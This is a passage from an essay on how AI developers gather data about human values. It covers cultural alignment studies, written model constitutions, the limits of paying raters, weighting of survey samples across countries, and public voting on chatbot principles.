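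Well-targeted data can still change a model considerably. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on examples built from each country's survey answers, then tested its advice against a different study of national cultures. The training reduced the model's distance from the target countries by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives, including training on Community Alignment. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new answers more typical of their countries, but they saw only the prompts on which the automatic scores differed most, which made any change easier to notice.

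Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, in published documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, which replaces many of the human ratings. If that works well, the model's values come largely from the employees who write the principles, and very little from the data market.

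The evidence on how well training shapes a model's values is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

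How many judgements developers would buy depends on which of the two is closer to the truth. If a few good documents change a model's behaviour everywhere, a developer needs hardly any outside raters for values. If the effects stay narrow, the developer needs examples from every kind of situation, including Nigerian family disputes its staff know nothing about, so whom it hires matters a great deal.

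### Why willingness to pay is a poor guide to values

When a developer buys too little tax data, its accountant customers get bad answers and can switch to another product, which gives the developer a reason to buy more. Values don't work this way, because many of the people affected are neither customers nor sellers of data. A model's advice to a manager on whom to dismiss affects the employees, and its advice to a daughter on her father's care affects the father. The sale of ratings does not account for these effects, which makes them an especially broad data externality.

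Suppose a chatbot's advice about caring for elderly parents will affect 1,000 people. Six hundred would each pay $1 to have it favour care within the family, and the other 400 would each pay $10 to have it stress everyone's independence. Independence wins on willingness to pay, $4,000 to $600. The second group may care more, or it may just have more money, and we can't tell which from the totals.

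The price of a rating carries even less information about the rater's values. Raters charge for their time, so ratings are cheapest where wages are low. They charge the same whether they are indifferent to an answer or think it is morally wrong. People who deeply object to AI may refuse to rate at any price, and then the data won't include their objections.

A defender of the market could say that different models should suit different people, and that customers can choose among them. This is a good answer for a chatbot's tone, or for how much religion it brings into a conversation about grief. Kirk and colleagues' finding that no single model pleased even half of their American participants supports it. It works less well when one person chooses the model and another bears the result.

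A better argument for paying is that unpaid data are also selective. The web overrepresents people with time, education and a good connection, and volunteers must be able to work without pay. Paying nine pounds an hour lets a cleaner take part as easily as a student. I would expect this effect to be large, but the evidence is weaker than it should be because money reaches only people whom a recruiter can reach. Despite careful quotas, more than 65% of PRISM's participants were white, and over 40% came from Britain or the United States, according to Agarwal and colleagues. To check their own models, they could offer $8 an hour through the recruitment site Prolific, but it had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there.

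### Samples, consultations and votes

A developer could instead use surveys that already reach such people. Agarwal and colleagues started from interviews with 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries. For a first version, they took 100 people from each of 20 countries, kept the questions about how people ought to live, and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests with a preferred and a rejected reply. This produced about 500,000 examples. The conversion lost some information about people's countries. A simple program correctly guessed which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers, but 78% of the time using the examples. The survey also hadn't asked people what a chatbot should say.

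Even a perfect sample needs a weighting rule. Counting every country equally gives one Icelander thousands of times the influence of one Indian, while counting every person equally lets India and China dominate the result, so that a small country's customs hardly affect it. Wightman and colleagues weighted countries equally so that populous ones wouldn't drive their averages, which is sensible for a measurement but contestable as a way of choosing a model's values.

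Voting on principles is a direct way to find out which values people want a model to have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and to propose their own, as Anthropic described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They assembled a constitution from the statements with broad support and trained a model on it. Roughly half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written itself. The model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias on tests about social groups.

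Each participant had the same vote whatever they earned, and nobody had to sell anything. But the method left out statements that divided the voters, so a constitution written this way gives least guidance on the subjects people argue about most. Only Americans voted, though people elsewhere use the same kind of model. Kirk and colleagues add that asking people isn't enough unless developers act on the answers, and no developer has to. A company could buy medical cases at the market price, put its principles to a vote, and still decide by itself what to do with the result.
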